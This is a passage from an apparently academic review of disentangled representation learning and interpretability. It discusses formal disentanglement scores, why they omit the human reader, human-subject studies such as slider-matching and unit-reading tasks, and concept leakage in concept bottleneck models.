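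Pairs of images that share a factor show how an assumption of this kind helps. Suppose somebody supplies pairs in which the shape has moved horizontally but kept its height. One number of code A stays the same within each pair, while both numbers of code B change, so a learner can use the pairs to choose code A over code B. The second number of code C also stays the same, so ruling out code C would require a further assumption, such as that the code changes smoothly. Even with that assumption, the learner could not rule out a code that stored the cube of h. Someone also had to decide that keeping the height fixed was the useful way to form pairs.

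Eastwood and colleagues add a score called explicitness, which measures how easily a predictor can use a code. They train predictors of increasing capacity, plot error against capacity and measure the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. Explicitness is highest when the simplest predictor does as well as any other. Code B has perfect explicitness for a linear predictor despite its disentanglement score of 0, while code C needs a more flexible predictor to undo the shuffle. Explicitness therefore ranks code B above code C, as most people would.

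However, a representation that is easy for a predictor to use can be hard for a person to use. Eastwood and colleagues note that explicitness depends on the kind of predictor and what it is for. In their tests on images with seven generative factors, an autoencoder with seven dimensions scored 0.71 for explicitness and one with 500 dimensions scored 0.93. The extra dimensions helped simple predictors, but no person could keep 500 numbers in mind.

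## Why the formal accounts leave the reader out

Most researchers who proposed these definitions and scores wanted codes that people could understand. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) describes a disentangled representation as one that isolates the factors "in a way that is interpretable to humans", but its formal definition requires each part of the code to contain all the information about one factor and nothing else. Code C, which shuffles a shape's horizontal position, therefore meets the requirement as fully as code A, which stores that position unchanged.

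Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, argue that researchers need to know how people perceive things to decide what counts as a generative factor. They borrow a distinction from epistemology between simple ideas, such as an apple's colour, shape and taste, and complex ideas that people build from them, such as the apple itself. They propose that dimensions for simple ideas should be independent, while dimensions for complex ideas need not be. But they evaluated their method on dSprites, the set of artificial images of shapes, using five scores computed from its labels. For other images, they relied on their own inspection of the pictures. They did not test whether other people found the codes easier to understand.

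Researchers state some of the reasons for this omission themselves. Other reasons are only inferences from what they did.

### Factors that someone has already named

The most plainly stated reason is that the formal accounts assume the factors are interpretable from the start. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* defines generative factors as "interpretable factors" that describe the difference between any two examples. Under that definition, a code that recovers the factors seems to be interpretable automatically.

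The same paper shows that whether a code is disentangled depends on the choice of generative factors. A rectangle's length and width determine its shape, but so do its diagonal and width. For example, a rectangle that is 3 wide with a diagonal of 5 must be 4 long. Either pair could serve as the generative factors, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. The paper uses length and width and assumes that the meaning of the factors is "given to us and fixed", but whoever fixed it had already decided what a reader would find natural.

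The makers of benchmarks also leave the reader out. Nearly everyone has words for the size, rotation and position of the shapes in dSprites, so it is easy to forget that somebody chose these factors. *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (2021) says that some factors, such as position, exist in physics, but "humans decide the components". Its example is the use of red, green and blue as primary colours, which depends partly on human biology.

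The choice is easier to see when the data are messier. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, studied systems that recommend films, music, businesses and books. They knew of no public dataset that listed the true factors behind people's tastes, so they made their own. For children's books, they started from the virtual shelves where users of the website Goodreads file books. They merged shelves with similar names and dropped those whose names they did not consider meaningful, such as "to-read" and "books-i-own". A dimension that accurately tracked which books people own would therefore get no credit. For the other datasets, a computer sorted the 100 most popular tags into 20 clusters, and a person may not be able to name every cluster.

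Researchers may overlook the reader because such factors are so familiar, but this is only an inference, and it does not apply to all researchers. Rudin and colleagues, for example, say that people manually choose the concepts a network is trained to separate, and they list how to choose good ones as an open challenge.

### Scores, proofs and other uses

Locatello and colleagues could evaluate 12,600 models with six scores because no person had to look at any of the codes. Researchers wanted scores of this kind. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) calls the lack of a sound quantitative measure an obstacle to progress. Dervishaj and colleagues complain that earlier work on recommender systems judged disentanglement mostly by visual inspection, which made it unclear whether the findings would hold for other models and datasets.

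Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) note in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that having people label the concepts in individual images can be prohibitively expensive. A score based on known factors needs labels too, but these are free for artificial images. Even when researchers have to pay for labels, they pay once and can reuse them for every new model, whereas a user study needs new participants each time.

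Computed scores are not always dependable. *Disentangling by Factorising* describes a model that stored the position and size of shapes but not their rotation, yet got a perfect result on Higgins and colleagues' score. The classifier behind that score could presumably answer "rotation" whenever position and size both differed between the paired images. When Dervishaj and colleagues tried to reproduce published disentanglement scores, they got 0.188 for β-VAE on a set of film ratings, compared with the 0.745 an earlier study had reported.

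The formal accounts may also leave the reader out because they rely on mathematical proofs. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) restates the definitions in terms of sets, functions and products. Such objects must stay the same throughout a proof, whereas readers learn new words and change their minds about what they want to know. This explanation is an inference, though one paper comes close to illustrating it. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) separates how much information a code holds about a factor from how simply it holds it, then sets the second aside ("we omit latent code simplicity from consideration"). Simplicity is what distinguishes code A from code C. Proofs can include readers, however, as Marconato and colleagues later showed by putting a human observer into the mathematics.

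Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, give the most direct explanation. They say that researchers have rarely tried to make unsupervised models interpretable, partly because the word implies a match with human-defined concepts, which "sounds impossible" for a model that learns without labels.

Disentanglement also had uses that need no reader. Whitney thought it unreasonable to use a huge amount of data to learn a new representation for every task when the tasks have a lot in common. Google's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) lists abstract reasoning, curiosity-driven exploration and the transfer of learned behaviour to new conditions. Almudévar and Ortega list fairer decisions and control over what a generative model produces alongside interpretability. A bank that removes information about gender from a representation can check the result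 without understanding the remaining dimensions.

Researchers state these uses openly but do not give them as the reason for leaving readers out. Controlling a generative model still requires a reader, because somebody has to know what each control does. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the controls such models need as "interpretable".

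### How disentanglement researchers cite Lipton and Miller

No prominent disentanglement paper appears to cite Lipton or Miller as a reason for leaving the reader out, although Lipton had called interpretability ill-defined, which would have given disentanglement researchers a good excuse to ignore it.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite both of them for the opposite purpose. They mention the criticism that interpretability is ill-defined, but add that several researchers have measured it anyway. They cite Miller, along with Doshi-Velez and Kim, for the view that a model is interpretable if people can understand it well enough in an appropriate context, which researchers can test by giving people tasks. By this standard, they argue, disentanglement scores are "not grounded in human factors", and researchers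 only presume that the true factors are interpretable.

The idea that an ill-defined term is easy to set aside is therefore a fairly weak inference. Bengio and colleagues had left the reader out of their account in 2012, four years before Lipton's paper. Disentanglement also had no agreed definition, according to both Wang and Yao and Almudévar and Ortega, and researchers responded by proposing more definitions. The lack of a definition does not seem to deter researchers who care about a property.

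### Interpretability as prediction by a person

Three works kept the word "interpretable" and tried to explain what it adds to disentanglement. For Whitney, a code is interpretable if a person can predict how changes in the scene affect the code and how changes in the code affect the scene. He expected disentangled codes to pass this test only for data similar to human experience.

His methods show how much a person can contribute before the test begins. To train his network on faces, he used batches of images in which only one chosen property changed, such as the angle of the face. The network held all the other numbers constant across the batch, so the number reserved for the angle had to account for every difference between the images. The network learned to use that number for the angle because he had decided in advance that the angle should have its own dimension.

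Elsewhere in the thesis, he measured disentanglement without reference to people. The model there has several small functions and gives each one a weight for every input. His measure is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With eight functions and equal weights of 1/8, it is √(8 × 1/64) ≈ 0.35, and he calls this case totally entangled. If one function gets all the weight, the measure is 1. A model could reach 1 even if nobody could say what any of its functions did.

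The strength of Whitney's definition is that an experimenter could test whether a code fails it for a particular person by asking that person for predictions, though Whitney's experiments did not include this test. The definition also indicates where disentanglement should help. But it does not provide a numerical measure, and it refers only to "a human", without specifying whose predictions count.

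### Interpretability as information about a listed concept

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, also start from people. They want each part of a representation to correspond to a concept "defined by humans", and they point out that informative, independent dimensions may still not match any such concept. Their solution is to give the model a list of predefined concepts. A dimension z is fully interpretable with respect to a concept y on the list if

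I(z; y) = H(z) = H(y).

Here H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is, and I is the information that the dimension z and the concept y share. The equation holds when each value of the concept corresponds to exactly one value of the dimension, and vice versa. If z satisfies only I(z; y) = H(y), it determines the concept but may also contain other information, and Do and Tran call it partially interpretable.

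They propose two scores for this. Let z* be the dimension with the most information about y, and z° the one with the second most. The scores are

RMIG = I(z*; y) − I(z°; y)

JEMMIG = H(z*, y) − I(z*; y) + I(z°; y),

where H(z*, y) is the entropy of the pair. A high RMIG and a low JEMMIG are good.

For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of the 16 cells of a four-by-four grid. Its column then has an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. We can score three ways of storing the column, assuming no other dimension carries information about it.

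| How the code stores the column | RMIG | JEMMIG |
|---|---|---|
| As 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 2 | 0 |
| As 3, 1, 4, 2 in order | 2 | 0 |
| Together with the row, as one number from 1 to 16 | 2 | 2 |

Unlike RMIG, JEMMIG detects that the last code mixes two concepts. Neither score distinguishes the shuffled columns from the ordered ones. A person could memorise a shuffle of four columns but would struggle with a thousand, and even then the two codes would get the same scores.

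A computer can check Do and Tran's definition, which still applies when researchers know only some of the factors. Do and Tran also notice that a dimension could get ideal scores in Eastwood and Williams's framework and still contain information that belongs to none of the listed factors.

The formal accounts reduce the reader to a list of concepts, and the definition does not restrict what can go on the list. If the list included the number of letters in an object's Arabic name, as in Whitney's imaginary videos, a dimension that stored this number would count as fully interpretable, even for viewers who know no Arabic. Do and Tran briefly consider people when they require, among other things, that a good score agree with what researchers see when they inspect the images.

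### Interpretability as a small, simple change in a picture

Zhu and colleagues wanted to do without the list. They accept that, without labels, a model cannot identify exactly which concepts people want, such as which of the usual ways of describing colour they prefer. But they think the concepts people find natural share some general features, and they built two guesses about these features into a model that generates images.

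One guess is that an interpretable dimension changes the picture in a consistent place. For example, a dimension for a person's fringe should affect the top of the face but not the background. The model therefore learns a mask for each dimension, made of a few soft-edged rectangles, and the dimension can change the picture only inside its mask.

The other guess is that the change should look simple. During training, the model generates two images whose codes differ in one randomly chosen number, and a second network estimates both codes from the images. If its estimate of the changed number is off by 0.4 in each image, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For an unchanged number, the penalty depends only on the average of the two estimates, so if one is 0.4 too high and the other 0.4 too low, there is no penalty. Mistakes about the changed number are therefore penalised more, which encourages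 the model to make the effect of each dimension easy to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues also turned simplicity into a score. They move along a dimension in 50 small steps, use an image-recognition network called VGG16 to measure how much each picture differs visually from the one before, and add up the differences. They illustrate this with pictures of a room in which one number controls the wall colour and another the floor colour. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each number changes both colours. As with codes A and B, the statistics are the same either way, but the total visual difference is smallest when each number controls one colour.

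This provides a reason to prefer one set of axes, which the data alone cannot do under the impossibility theorem. The score should also favour code A over code C, because the shape would make large jumps as the shuffled number gradually changed. It might not distinguish code A from code B, which stores positions along the diagonals, because a diagonal slide may look no more complicated than a horizontal one.

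The drawback is that a vision network and guesses about people in general take the place of the reader. The guess about location is doubtful even for some familiar properties of images, such as overall brightness, and it has no obvious meaning for share prices or medical records. Zhu and colleagues compared their score with label-based scores on 1,800 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. The rank correlation with Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score was 0.44. It rose to 0.72 when they considered only models with more than four active dimensions, because a model could otherwise do well by leaving out some of the factors. This is evidence that the score can find disentangled models without labels, but the comparison didn't test whether people can read those models.

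### A division of labour or a change of subject

Leemann and colleagues make a good case for studying factors without readers. They argue that if a method cannot recover known components, there is no sign that it will be reliable in practice. They describe a real image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. A concept-based explanation showed that darkness had contributed to the mistake, and most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures turned out to have dark backgrounds. If the method had mixed darkness with another concept, even a careful reader could have blamed the wrong thing. On this view, mathematicians can first make sure that a code separates the factors, and psychologists can then find out who understands it.

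The objection is that separation is not enough. Code C is disentangled but unreadable, and Marconato and colleagues point out that a dimension of a disentangled code can assign the same number to different values of its factor. For instance, a dimension that stored only a shape's distance from the vertical centre line would depend on horizontal position alone, but it would not show whether the shape was on the left or the right.

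Researchers also sometimes report a measure of how a code is organized as if it measured whether people can read the code. Dervishaj and colleagues say they knew of no method for quantifying how interpretable a representation is, so they devised two. They train a classifier to predict each factor from the code, measure how much each classifier relies on each dimension, and give a high score when different classifiers rely on different dimensions. Their disentanglement score, taken from Eastwood and Williams, uses the same classifiers and is high for much the same pattern. They conclude that disentanglement and interpretability are closely related, but scores calculated this similarly would probably agree whether or not anyone could read the code. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) also calls three computed measures of how well parts of a code match particular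 skills "interpretability metrics."

Even the half that needs no reader is harder than the scores suggest. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and found that most features were sensitive to only one of these concepts. But changing the strongest feature for a concept while the model was running often altered other concepts too. Someone who knows that a feature responds to the past tense could therefore mispredict the effect of turning it up, and predicting such effects is half of Whitney's test.

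Researchers can reasonably leave out the reader when they claim only to have recovered factors that somebody listed. But calling the result interpretable is a claim about people, which an account without a reader doesn't address. Leaving that question to other researchers works only if someone studies it, and as late as 2021 Ross and colleagues knew of no study that had compared disentanglement scores with what people could understand.

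## Tests of representations on people, 2018–2026

Experimenters first tested people on simpler models whose inputs had familiar names, such as floor area and number of bathrooms in a model that prices apartments. Even though people did not have to work out what each input meant, they often did not behave as the designers of clear models expected.

### Clear models and unusual apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. An experimenter can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of a model's inputs, and then measure what people do. In their four experiments, 3,800 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model.

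The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its inputs and its prediction. A fifth group worked without a model. All participants saw the same eight facts about every apartment, and both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. The two-input model was

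price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

People who saw this formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw all eight weights were worst. But people who saw the formula did not follow the model more closely than those who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have made smaller errors on average if they had copied the model.

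The models also did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. For an invented apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gives $1,516,000, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

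Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment's odd mix of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among participants who also read a warning that the apartment was unusual. Both results fit the explanation, but participants in the third experiment also had their own first guess in front of them, which may have anchored their final answer.

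Visible weights did help the experimenters, who were looking for a weakness in the model. They noticed how much it valued a bathroom and used this to design the misleading apartments. The participants had a different task, which was to estimate a price. The number of inputs may also matter for some purposes and not others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, a 2020 paper, found no evidence that the number of inputs affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

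### The cost of a new concept

Researchers who want a simpler model have to decide what to simplify. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one observation would change the answer.

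The researchers recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers but analysed data from only 367, because most of the others failed the practice questions. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
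| One more newly defined concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |
| Leaving concepts inside the rules instead of naming them separately | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

New concepts slowed people down the most in both settings. The effects of extra lines and terms were statistically reliable in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was not reliable in either. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

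The last row surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to save time. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A reader who meets an unfamiliar dimension of a representation also has to learn a new concept, and naming the dimension does not remove the need to learn it. However, the participants had to use every new concept to reach an answer, whereas someone reading a code can often ignore most of it.

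### Matching a target with sliders

Ross and colleagues moved from models with named inputs to learned representations. They gave participants a picture or curve, a target, and one slider for each dimension of the representation. Participants had to move the sliders until the picture or curve matched the target.

Let g be the network that turns a code z into a picture x. The experimenter samples two codes, z and z′, and shows the participant g(z) and the target g(z′). The participant changes z until the distance between the two pictures is at most a threshold ε. For black-and-white images, this distance is roughly the share of the shapes' combined area where they do not overlap. The first tests required 90% agreement, so ε was 0.1. Participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

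In each question, people therefore see the effect of every dimension and can tell at once whether a movement helped. Ross and colleagues expected that people could solve some questions without understanding the code, but that those who understood it would be faster and more reliable.

They used dSprites and a set of curves called Sinelines, in which the height of a curve at time t is

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

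The five generative factors are the slope, the starting height, and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave. For each dataset, fifteen Mechanical Turk workers each tried three five-dimensional codes in random order and answered five questions for each code. One code consisted of the true factors, one came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), and one came from a plain autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without any pressure to keep its dimensions independent.

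The completion rate in the table is the share of questions people solved. The disentanglement score is Eastwood and Williams's. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| | Disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
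| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

In both datasets, people completed more questions with the more disentangled codes. The difference between the true factors and the plain autoencoder remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE fell between them, but its ranking was less certain. This is good evidence that people can use a thoroughly disentangled code better than a thoroughly entangled one, at least when the factors are as familiar as size and position.

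The evidence that the score tracks what people find easy is weaker between those extremes. The two VAEs had the same score, but people found the one for dSprites much harder. The score is an average, so it does not show which factors a code has mixed. In a small study where participants thought aloud, one person noticed that two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally. Code B, which stores positions along the diagonals, would do the same, but the VAE's paths were also curved. The participant found this confusing and had to experiment more. The VAE for Sinelines mixed the properties of the wave together, but it kept slope and height separate from the wave and from each other. Another participant soon worked out what those two sliders did.

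### Handwritten digits and the labels people gave

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits for which nobody knows the true factors. With five dimensions per code and 15 new participants for each model, the completion rates were 0.38 for the plain autoencoder and 0.40 for the VAE. Two methods designed to disentangle without labels did better. InfoGAN reached 0.51, and β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between dimensions, reached 0.62. A version of β-TCVAE that learned from digit labels reached 0.73. The 15 scores for each model varied a lot, so the order of the middle models is uncertain.

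The best model succeeded partly because people had supplied one of its concepts, the digit. Participants chose the digit with buttons and used the sliders only for its style. In a separate study, all ten students found this model easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, and many said that being able to choose the number helped.

The students also named dimensions as they worked. Of the five who used the five-dimensional codes, four independently called the labelled model's buttons "number", "class" or "digit", and all five described one of its sliders as some kind of rotation or skew. No dimension of the plain autoencoder got more than one label. With β-TCVAE, one student could tell what some sliders did physically but had trouble finding an agreed word for it.

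The published completion rates probably understate the difference between easy and hard codes. The MNIST analysis left out anyone who solved none of the seven questions. With ten dimensions, this removed 58% of the people who tried the plain autoencoder and 12% of those who tried the labelled model. Among the rest, the average completion rates were 0.35 and 0.71. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower these averages to about 0.15 and 0.62.

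### Why true factors can be hard to read

For comparison, Ross and colleagues gave other participants a more conventional test. Participants saw a picture or curve and judged whether one hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To help, they were shown either groups of examples with low, medium and high values, or rows of pictures in which only that dimension changed.

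This test did not reliably distinguish the codes. When participants saw groups of examples from dSprites, they were right 75% of the time with the true factors and 61% with the plain autoencoder. On Sinelines the order reversed, with 65% for the true factors and 81% for the plain autoencoder. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a working test should have shown a clear advantage for the true factors.

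The test went wrong because people matched the question to the examples by eye, without trying to work out what the dimension meant, according to comments from those who thought aloud. The autoencoder's examples of low and high values for Sinelines were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial. The true factors could be hard to match because different values could look almost the same.

Phase runs from 0 to 2π, a full circle, and then starts again. The "low" examples came from the lowest 1 to 5% of values, about 4 to 18 degrees, and the "high" examples from about 342 to 356 degrees. These numbers are at opposite ends of the range, but the waves are only 7 to 36 degrees apart. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. People's answers about rotation and phase were close to guessing, while their answers about shape, size and slope were nearly all correct.

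A disentangled code can therefore be hard to read even if nobody has shuffled it. Storing an angle as a point on a circle, as in Higgins and colleagues' grid example, would remove the jump from 2π to 0, but the reader would have to combine two numbers to learn the angle. Other factors in Sinelines are hard to read because the effect of one depends on the value of another. For instance, changing the wave's frequency hardly changes the curve when the amplitude is close to zero.

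The display also affected how well people did. When only the horizontal position changed along a row of pictures, the shape moved in the same direction as the row, and people had trouble reading its position. When only the vertical position changed, they were right almost every time. Horizontal position is no less familiar than vertical, so a researcher who used only this display could have mistaken a problem with the layout for a problem with the code.

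The two tasks also correspond roughly to the two halves of Whitney's test. With the sliders, people learn how changing the code changes the picture, and in the guessing task they judge the code from the picture. Someone might use a phase slider well but be unable to tell from a curve whether its phase is 10 degrees or 350. Researchers who claim that people understand a dimension should say which of these tasks people can do.

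### Reading single units in vision networks

Another group of researchers tested people on units, which are single dimensions, or channels, of the internal representation of a network that classifies photographs. Many researchers interpret a unit by looking at images that activate it strongly. These can be real photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a computer makes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activity.

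Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw examples that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples and 92% with photographs, which the experimenters had included as a simple baseline. Guessing would have given 50%.

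In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with this kind of network did no better than the others. The task required people to notice patterns in everyday photographs, where knowing how a network works gives little advantage, so expertise may still matter in other tasks.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested something closer to causal knowledge. Participants saw an image with a square patch covering one of two places, and judged which position would change the unit's activity more. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no examples at all, so their ordinary sense of what matters in a picture evidently helped. The details of the task can make it too easy. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, a 2023 paper that adapted the test for 191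 people, reports that a patch often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then asked whether people find the units of larger and more accurate networks easier to read. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. People were right about 80% of the time when shown photographs as examples, and no model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Some units were much easier to read than others, even within the same model.

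The 80% figure comes from an easy test, in which one of the new photographs activated the unit more than almost any other in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with photographs that activated the unit less strongly, though still more than 99% of photographs did. People's accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. The units people understood best in the easy test were not necessarily the ones they understood best in the harder tests.

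Code C, which keeps a shape's vertical position but shuffles its horizontal position, shows how misleading the easy test can be. Its first number is highest, near 3, when the shape is just under 2 to the right of centre, and lowest, near −3, when the shape is just to the right of centre. Someone who saw only these extremes would probably think the number means "how far to the right", and would answer every easy question correctly. But a shape on the far left gets a number somewhere in the middle, and this plausible name for the dimension would be wrong for most images.

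These tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with 30 people each would cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so others could build automatic measures that agree with human judgments.

### A correlation without readers

In a 2025 study of recommender systems, Dervishaj and colleagues used automatic measures that nobody had checked in this way, and found correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between disentanglement and interpretability. The study involved no human participants, although its correlations look like stronger support for disentanglement than the slider experiments provide.

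The interpretability score is calculated with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. It runs from 0, if the classifiers for different factors rely equally on the same dimensions, to 1, if they share no dimensions.

Suppose one classifier predicts whether a shape is right of centre and another predicts whether it is above centre. With code B, both classifiers rely equally on both numbers, so the score is 0. With code C, each relies on a different number, so the score is 1, provided the classifiers can learn the shuffled intervals. The measure therefore gives code C the higher score, although most people would find it harder to read than code B.

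### What success on a task shows

Tests with people have a related weakness, because someone can do well on them without understanding the code. When the students in Ross and colleagues' study could not make sense of the sliders, several moved them one at a time and watched the agreement percentage. One said this took so little thought that they could have held a conversation while doing it.

This method could even work for code C. A person could drag the shuffled slider from end to end and stop when the shape landed on the target. They would complete the question without knowing where the shape would jump next. The completion rate would not show this, although the distance they moved the slider might.

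Ross and colleagues consider whether such trial and error could explain their results. The plain autoencoder can draw a wider variety of digits than the others, so people searching at random would have had more possibilities to try. But the true factors for Sinelines can produce every curve in the dataset, and people did best with them. Participants also improved most consistently on the codes they said they understood. They could often move each slider once, in the right direction, before going on to the next. Together with the matching labels, this is good evidence that many of them had learned what the dimensions did.

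People can also fail the task even when they understand the code. On MNIST, eight of the ten students complained that the agreement percentage did not match how similar the digits looked to them. A student could know exactly which slider makes a line thicker and still run out of time before the percentage was high enough.

Researchers disagree about how to judge simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended them as cheaper proxies for real work. According to Ross and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues judge a proxy task by how well it predicts performance on a later, more realistic task. On that view, people's ability to match pictures matters little unless it predicts how well they will use the model.

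Ross and colleagues object that performance on the later task need not reflect understanding. In a laboratory, the later task is usually a proxy too, so the comparison shows only that one proxy predicts another. They prefer to start with two codes, one of which is clearly easier to understand, and check whether the task distinguishes them. The slider task did, but the guessing task did not.

The apartment experiments support Buçinca and colleagues' concern. The people who were best at predicting the simple model's output did not make better use of its predictions, and seeing the weights made people worse at correcting a large mistake. A company that chose its model by the prediction task alone could easily have expected the opposite. The experiments also support Ross and colleagues' view that understanding and performance differ, since people understood the two-input model better without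 making better decisions.

Which test to use therefore depends on the claim. The slider task suits a biologist who wants to learn what each dimension of a code means, but a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses needs to measure how often diagnoses are wrong. Ross and colleagues' check also requires a pair of codes for which researchers already agree which is easier to understand. The team could assume that size and position are easier to understand than an autoencoder's mixtures, but researchers might not agree on which version of a code for gene activity or share prices should be easier.

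## The reader put into the mathematics: concepts, names and leakage (2020–2026)

Researchers can avoid arguing about which learned code is easier to read by naming its dimensions before training. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models to do this in 2020. People label the training images with concepts, such as "red" or "has a tail", and the network learns to predict those labels from the image and then the answer from the labels.

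Most of these models have two stages, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). One function, g, turns the input x into concept values, and a second function, f, computes the answer, f(g(x)), using only those values. The second function is typically a linear or logical rule.

Suppose a model calls an apple ripe when the score 2 × red + soft − 1.5 is above zero. For an apple photographed in blue light, the network estimates "red" at 0.2 and "soft" at 0.9, so the score is −0.2. A person who knows the apple is red can change "red" to 1, which raises the score to 1.4, so the model calls the apple ripe. The explanation of the answer is also short, because it lists only two concept values and their weights.

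The labels also specify which properties the network should separate, so the theorem that unlabelled data cannot determine the factors does not apply. But all of this depends on the value called "red" containing only information about redness.

### How a named concept leaks

In 2021, Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. reported that this often fails, even when people have labelled every concept. A dimension named after one concept can also contain information about something else, which is called concept leakage. Marconato et al. give the example of a value for "red" that is also high for a few blue objects. If the model accepts one of these blue objects because of that value, the explanation will be that the object is red.

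They also describe an experiment on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes. The experimenters train a network to predict a shape's kind and size from images in which the shape is always at the centre, then stop training it. They move the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner and train a second model to predict which corner is closer, using only the first network's values for kind and size. Kind and size have nothing to do with position, so when the second model does better than chance, those values must contain information about position.

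Nothing in the first stage of training rewarded the network for storing position. A likely reason for the leak is that the network had never processed a shape away from the centre, so its errors in estimating kind and size depended on where the shape was.

Leakage can also occur on familiar images. Havasi and colleagues considered a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur", which both animals have. Suppose every animal in the images has a tail, and the network gives "tail" a value of 0.95 for each cat and 0.99 for each dog. Rounded to 0 or 1, these values are correct for every image. Yet a second model can identify every animal by putting the boundary at 0.97. Researchers often judge concepts by how well they match the labels, and that score would be perfect here.

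Havasi and colleagues attribute such leaks to storing a yes-or-no concept as a continuous number. Rounding would fix this one, but a concept stored as 0 or 1 can leak too. Suppose the network misses the tail on a fifth of the cats and on none of the dogs. A second model that answers "cat" when the tail is missing and "dog" otherwise will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. Continuous values leave more room for leaks, but Marconato and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a failure to separate the named concepts from everything else.

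### A machine and a person look at the same image

Labels usually come from existing datasets, so even without leakage they may not describe the concepts of the person who will read the model. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Two people can also use the same word differently.

Marconato and colleagues therefore include the person in the mathematics. Generative factors G produce an image X. The machine turns X into its dimensions M, and the person turns the same X into their own concepts H. H can differ between people and can depend on the task, whereas Do and Tran used one list of concepts for everybody.

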